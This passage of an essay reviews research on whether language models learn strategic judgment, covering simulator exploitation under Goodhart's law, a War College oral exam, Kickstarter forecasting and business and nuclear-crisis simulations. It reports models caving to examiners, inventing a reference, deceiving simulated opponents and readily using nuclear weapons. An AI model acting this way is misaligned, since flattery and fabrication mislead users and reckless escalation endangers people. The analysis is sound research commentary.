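An alternative is to simulate a war or a market and let the model practise there, but Reed gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. The first is that a system practising in isolation can't tell whether it is improving at the real task or only at the test. Even in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a well-known test. A test of how to become president would presumably be a much worse measure of real skill.

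Reed's title refers to this problem. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An invented example shows how this can make practice harmful. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A simulator scores 999 plans in every 1,000 correctly. The remaining plan exploits a mistake in the simulator, so it scores 20 there but would really yield −5. The model tries some plans at random and adopts the highest-scoring one.

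| Plans tried | Average score in the simulator | Average result in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | −5.0 |

A little practice helps, but with more, the model will almost certainly find the simulator's mistake, and its real results will collapse while its scores in the simulator keep rising. If the simulator had no such mistakes, unlimited practice would help. Branavan and colleagues had such a simulator because their program practised in copies of the game it was playing. AlphaZero had one too, because the rules of chess are complete and known.

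Reed's second reason is more speculative. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. Millions of customers reveal what they want by what they buy, and no simulator can contain preferences that nobody has yet formed or shown. Reed illustrates the general problem with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Before each game, Reed spends weeks preparing a strategy from online advice, then finds that the plan is almost irrelevant after the first five minutes.

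Applied strictly, this argument would also rule out much human competence. Nobody practises being president before taking office, and most officers in peacetime armies learn from exercises, wargames and books. These officers are not hopeless when a war begins, though they make serious mistakes at first. Reed could rightly answer that officers bring decades of dealing with real people to their first war, but a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing also brings some experience, even if it is second-hand.

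Another reader objected under Reed's essay by pointing to grokking, in which a neural network that seems only to have memorised its examples suddenly starts to handle new ones. If general skill can arrive this suddenly, AI might stop needing separate practice in every field sooner than Reed expects, though the reader conceded that nobody knows where the threshold is. The same reader suggested that AI companies could start with industries where deployment is easy and learn from managers' feedback there. This fits Reed's account quite well, since it is a form of deployment.

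Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), a blog post that doesn't mention Reed, argues that AI's past progress makes it doubtful that AI will keep improving at code and mathematics but never learn strategic planning. Its evidence is that AI could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and now settles old mathematical conjectures. The post is right to warn against treating today's weaknesses as permanent, but its main examples, code and mathematics, are fields with quick and reliable checks, where Reed would also have expected progress.

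Better evidence may come soon from commercial games. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives only about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the other debater, puts it above 50 percent. Yet even Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop that sells many complex strategy games. If that happens, Reed's point about Dominion will be out of date, but the effect on the larger argument would depend on how the AI learned to win. A model that won an unfamiliar strategy game after reading the rules would be strong evidence against Reed, whereas one that had first played the game a million times would be further evidence for the value of practice.

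Strategic writing could make simulations better. The Diplomacy result suggests that practice needs realistic simulated people, and language models first learn to predict what people will say. A model could rehearse a negotiation against simulated ministers based on decades of speeches and cables. But if the simulated ministers give in to threats more easily than real ones, practice will teach the model to threaten, which is the risk in the table above.

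A small amount of real feedback can catch such errors. In the invented example, a single real trial of the plan that scored 20 would expose the error. A company can often run such a trial, such as by testing a new service in one city before offering it everywhere, and use any unexpected results to improve the simulator. A government, however, usually has to issue an ultimatum to find out whether it will work.

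## Language models tested against officers, managers and investors

Researchers have tested language models on explaining strategy to experts, forecasting which ventures will succeed, and making decisions in simulated companies and crises. Success at explaining is weak evidence of skill at forecasting or decision-making, because the experts never find out whether the strategy would have worked. Nearly all the models also had further training after they learned to predict text, so it is hard to tell what imitation contributed to the results.

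### An oral examination for senior officers

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four chatbots, tested in early 2026 without any course materials, all passed the oral examination that the college's students take after their core courses. Students know the 12 possible opening questions in advance. The examiners choose three, and for each one the student speaks for five minutes and then answers follow-up questions for ten. Eight examiners in three panels asked each chatbot two or three of these opening questions by voice and followed up as they would with an officer.

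The examiners gave separate grades for integrating ideas from the courses, for strategic thinking and for communication. For the top grade in strategic thinking, the rubric requires "exceptional thinking skills with a strategic perspective" and anticipation of other viewpoints. Candidates fail if they consistently make notable errors, such as logical fallacies. No grade depends on how a plan would turn out, so a well-argued plan could earn an A even if it would lose a war.

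| Model | Average mark (out of 4.33) | Lowest and highest mark | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | 3.33 and 4.33 | A |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 2.67 and 3.67 | B+ |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 3.00 and 3.67 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.00 and 3.67 | B+ |

Students need at least a B in all three categories to pass. ChatGPT's lowest mark was a B-minus, which would have failed a student if the panel had agreed on it. Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the calculation treats the marks as independent, even though each examiner gave several for the same performance.

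All eight examiners knew they were grading AI, which could have biased them in either direction. The models exceeded the expectations of an examiner who used chatbots only occasionally, while frequent users rated them below average. One examiner gave all four models grades in the A range but predicted below-average to failing grades in a survey afterwards. Six of the eight rated the models average or better overall compared with graduating students.

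The models showed more weaknesses under follow-up questioning than in their opening answers. ChatGPT invented a reference to the War College's curriculum, which it had never seen. When examiners told Grok that its answers were too operational, it agreed at once. When they challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." None of the models defended a position under pressure. Boyce and colleagues note that students sometimes give in too. In a chatbot, the habit may come from later training to please users rather than from strategists' writing.

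The models' training text almost certainly contained the material for good answers, because military doctrine, deterrence theory and the history of recent wars are all public. Officers learn from the same books, so this isn't cheating, but it means the examination mostly tested how well the models could select and arrange what others had written. When the examiners let the models choose a region to discuss, all four chose the Indo-Pacific, which Boyce and colleagues attribute to the amount of public material about it.

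Boyce and colleagues write that passing the examination doesn't show judgment, because it tests whether candidates have an adequate grasp of strategic frameworks, not whether they can make independent decisions when the stakes are high. They also conclude that wisdom remains a human strength, but the examination can't establish this. If it doesn't measure judgment, it can't show that the models lack it or that the officers who pass have it.

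### Models trained on doctrine

The Army had already tried training its own models on military text. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe TRACLM, a family of small models from an Army research centre. They downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens, and trained the first version to predict this text. The second version handled follow-up questions poorly. For the third, they used a larger model to turn the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, then trained TRACLM on these and 300,000 general ones.

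Unlike most models in these tests, TRACLM learned entirely by imitation. But Ruiz and Sell tested its knowledge of the Army with questions drawn from doctrine and assessments, so many of the answers would have been in the training text by design. Doctrine describes how officers should plan but contains few actual decisions and even fewer results, so a perfect score would show only that a model knew the doctrine.

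In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) make much larger claims for a military planning system. They report that 47 senior strategists rated its plans 8.42 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.89 for plans by human experts, and that it predicted geopolitical events 12 months ahead with 73.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.4 percent for experts.

The methods do not support these figures. The strategists who scored the plans were apparently the same 47 who had annotated the plans in the system's training data, so the system had already learned from their judgments. The forecasting test used decisions from 1945 to 2020, but the training texts run from 1900 to 2026, so they could have included the outcomes. The paper also contains basic errors. One row of shares in a chart of predicted enemy tactics adds up to 1.35 instead of 1, and the paper, dated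 January 2026, lists versions of the system from the second and fourth quarters of that year.

Even with better methods, the scores would be hard to interpret. Imanov and colleagues penalised the system during training for departing from doctrine, then asked officers educated in similar doctrine to judge its plans. The officers could have scored a plan highly because it was good or just because it was familiar.

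### What approval by experts proves

Any competent panel of experts will probably mark down a campaign plan that would run out of fuel in its second week or that contradicts its own objectives. Expert approval is therefore some evidence that a plan avoids well-known mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it would work, because experts can also reward good writing.

A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, described in Allen and McDonald's *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a business case that required combining noisy data about a company, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those who did not. Their written recommendations still received higher marks for quality, so a panel that saw only the documents would have preferred the group that was more often wrong.

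Agreement with experts has a similar weakness as a test of strategic judgment. In *Generative AI Evaluation Strategic Decisions*, Doshi and colleagues asked language models to rank 60 business models that AI had generated and 60 that people had entered in a competition. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but pooled rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Pooled rankings are therefore useful as a cheap substitute for an expert panel, but their agreement with the panel doesn't show whether it was right about the businesses.

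### Forecasting thirty live ventures

Felipe Csaszar had earlier found that a model's evaluations of start-up pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with those of venture capitalists, but he too worried that they might share biases. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde therefore compared forecasts with results for 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects all launched after the models' training ended, so no model could have learned the results from its training text. The researchers collected and registered the forecasts over three days in the autumn of 2025, and the last campaign closed about four weeks later.

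Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name, the website and the money raised so far. Each of 19 models compared all 30 projects in pairs, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers covered the same 870 comparisons, making three each. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without technology. They were current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital, not elite investors.

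Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the amounts that the projects eventually raised:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of projects and $d_i$ is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. They also measured how much money a forecaster's top five projects had raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. The last row of the table, which is not from their study, shows what a simple rule would have achieved.

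| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79 percent | Over 83 percent |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67 percent | 50 percent |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56 percent | 85 percent |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52 percent | Under 50 percent |
| Rule: physical products beat software | 0.54 | 69 percent | 42 percent |

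The rule comes from a pattern in the study's list of projects. None of the 17 apps, websites and other software projects raised more than $15,600, while eight of the 13 physical products raised more than $20,000. Someone who ranked every physical product above every piece of software, and otherwise chose at random, would on average have beaten all three investors and done slightly better than the average model, which scored 0.51.

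A rule like this is easy to find after seeing the results, so comparing the models with it was not a fair test. But a model trained on a lot of writing about crowdfunding could have learned beforehand that gadgets tend to raise more than apps. Csaszar and colleagues argue that the models' success is hard to explain as mere pattern matching because the ventures were new, but this pattern may have predated them.

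The best models did better than the rule, especially at finding the biggest successes. Two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, brought in 78 percent of the top five's money, so a forecaster had to find both to score well on that measure. The best investor missed at least one, while the managers, with their rankings pooled, found both despite ranking the rest little better than chance.

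The gap between the best model and the best investor is uncertain. With only 30 projects, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.063), just short of the usual standard for significance. The comparison also favours the models, because it takes the best of 19 models but the best of only three investors. However, several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini was not the only model to do well. The models scored slightly lower on a second set of 26 projects, which had no human competitors, and mostly the same models did well.

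### Whether predicting backers is strategic judgment

The Kickstarter task tests only part of strategic judgment. The forecasters had incomplete information, but they learned the results within weeks, and no rival reacted to their predictions. They also didn't have to run the ventures. Because all the forecasters had the same information, the task does measure something close to relative foresight, the standard Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed for leaders.

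Csaszar and colleagues argue that many strategic decisions start with a similar screening. Venture capital firms screen hundreds of proposals, and large companies sort through possible acquisitions before they look at any of them closely. A model that orders 79 percent of pairs correctly would be valuable at that stage. But a company that buys one of these businesses also has to predict how competitors and regulators will respond, and whether its own managers can make the merger work. Csaszar and colleagues say their test leaves out both.

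Kickstarter may also suit text predictors unusually well. Backers decide largely by reading a page of claims about a product that doesn't exist yet, so forecasting their decisions is close to predicting how people respond to a text. McBride placed deciding under real uncertainty among the tasks furthest from what models do well, but predicting a crowd's reaction to a sales pitch is probably much closer to their strengths. The amount raised also doesn't measure success, since a company can collect half a million dollars and never deliver the product.

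In the test, several models forecast new events better than people did from the same information. This answers Felin and Holweg's objection that models only look backward and so can't learn useful foresight from text. Csaszar and colleagues accept that the objection could still hold for an unfamiliar business in an emerging industry, where past examples would help less.

### Two exercises with a chatbot on the staff

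*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two military exercises from July 2025 in which participants used Donovan, a system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. In the first, a team in a course for Army staff officers asked Donovan for a plan early in a wargame about the Pacific. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players realised this half an hour later, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

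This is evidence about the team as well as the model. Csaszar and colleagues found that combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67, and they warn companies against letting weaker human judgment dilute a model's forecasts. The officers made the opposite mistake. To avoid both mistakes, a manager has to know whether the model or the person is better at the task, which is much easier to find out for predicting Kickstarter results than for making decisions in a war.

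In the second exercise, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan's first recommendation was much more aggressive than the students' final proposal. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator said that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan since it began to appear less in the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot make the inferences that an unprecedented situation requires. They argue that nothing in the scenario or the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the model had no reason to consider it. But Taiwan is one of the most discussed subjects in writing about China and the United States, and it must have appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data. The model's omission looks more like a failure to use available knowledge, similar to the gap between knowing and doing in simple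 games. The students failed in the same way, and the facilitator's remark suggests that they also focused on what people were writing about.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and give no scores for the model's advice. GPT-4o was also more than a year old by then. The two episodes are useful warnings about how staff officers might use such a system, but they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

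### Running a battery company

Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, about 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from an established type of battery, and the rest comes from a new technology, the supercapacitor. Every year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push down prices in the established business. The supercapacitor can replace the lost sales, but only after several years of research. Players who ignore it end up with a shrinking company, and those who spend too much on it too early run out of money.

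The simulation has no single measure of success, so Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue and the supercapacitor's revenue in the final year:

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{x_k - \min_k}{\max_k - \min_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is a run's result on measure $k$, and $\min_k$ and $\max_k$ are the worst and best results of any run. The human baseline for the models is the first attempts of 249 MBA students. It is only a rough guide, because the students played at home and their course covered exactly this kind of dilemma. Some of the later students may have used ChatGPT, though their instructors told them not to.

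GPT-3.5 and other early models did badly. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in early 2025, scored highest. It beat the students' average, as did o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But models that did better on most other tests, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below that average. They tended to make good profits from the old battery and neglect the new one. In one run, GPT-5 wrote that it would pause all research on the new technology because of its long lead times and poor fit with the current market.

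These models may have pursued a different goal, since nobody had told them what to maximise. Two of the three parts of the score reward growth, and the models' scores on those two were strongly correlated (0.76). An owner who wanted cash would have ranked GPT-5 higher. To check this, Allen and McDonald repeated the test with instructions to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still trailed the lighter models' original scores. With the same instructions, o3-mini did much worse, spending so heavily on the new technology that the simulation dismissed it early for its losses. Its good judgment in the first test therefore depended heavily on how the researchers had worded the prompt.

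Solutions to the Back Bay Battery simulation are available online, and four of six models could explain how to win it. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the introduction. When they asked about the simulation under its new name, two models replied that they had no information about it and the other four gave made-up answers. This makes it unlikely that the models reproduced a memorised solution.

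The kind of problem the simulation poses is easy to recognize. One of its creators was Clayton Christensen, who became famous for arguing that successful companies neglect the technologies that will replace their products. Anyone who knows his theory has a good idea of what will happen to the old battery. Allen and McDonald reasonably want to test whether models can apply general ideas of this kind. But a good score shows that a model can apply a well-known theory in a simulation that Christensen helped create, and a real market may not follow the theory.

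heise online's *AI as boss* describes another simulation, in which researchers at the University of Cambridge's business school had GPT-4o compete with students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank in a model of the American car industry. GPT-4o did better than the human participants on many measures, but it coped badly with unexpected events. We would expect something like this if its decisions came mainly from familiar patterns, though GPT-4o is an old model and more recent ones may cope better.

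### Crises between nuclear powers

Persuading or deterring a particular opponent is central to an international crisis, but neither company simulation required it. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a US-China crisis. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents.

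That last failure is the clearest evidence of weak strategic judgment, since a threat that deters a cautious leader may provoke a reckless one. Aggression is harder to evaluate because the choices were never played out in a real war. The study can show that models and experts disagreed, but not who was right. The experts are probably the safer guide, because a mistaken escalation could kill millions, but their restraint wasn't tested against real outcomes either.

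*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises Payne's own simulations, which ran newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) through more than 300 turns of nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and deliberately deceived them, which are real strategic skills. All three also readily used nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war against each other, so the models could not have learned from examples how one turns out.

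Language models may have learned how people write about nuclear crises. Novels, films and published wargames about them often end in war, partly because a crisis that ends quietly makes a dull story, so a model that continues a simulated crisis in the most familiar way might escalate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, whose full title gives Japanese as the language to ask in, investigates whether a language's cultural associations in the training text can make a model more restrained. If the same crisis leads to different advice in Japanese and English, some of the advice comes from what people have written in those languages rather than from an assessment of the crisis.

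An earlier experiment by Payne and Alloui-Cros did score the models' play. They entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate with or betray each other. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that, over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who betrayed it. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative, which was disastrous against hostile opponents, while Claude adapted flexibly. Payne found similar personalities in the nuclear simulations. Some models played the game badly even though all of them had probably been trained on a great deal of writing about how to play it well, since researchers have written about it for decades.

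### Separating imitation from later training

The differences between developers' models suggest that later training matters. The companies train their models on much of the same public text, so imitation alone is unlikely to explain why one company's models were ruthless and another's were trusting. The decline in the battery simulation also suggests this, because GPT-5 and its contemporaries were presumably no worse than earlier models at predicting text. Something in their later training may have made them favour safe profits.

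Results from Kickstarter are more mixed. A version of Grok 4 Fast that reasoned before answering picked projects that raised 89 percent of the top five's total, compared with 42 percent for the version that did not. But DeepSeek's ordinary chat model ranked the projects better overall than its reasoning model. Across the 19 models, better forecasts correlated with scores on a test of expert-level reasoning but not with scores on a test of broad knowledge. Developers train models on results to improve this kind of reasoning, but they don't publish enough to show how much that training contributed here.

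A cleaner test would start with a base model, before any later training. A researcher could give the model summaries of two new projects, add the words "The project that raised more money was the", and compare the probabilities it assigns to "first" and "second". Repeating the test after each later stage of training would show how much accuracy that stage added. Kickstarter would suit this test because new projects appear constantly and nobody yet knows how much they will raise.
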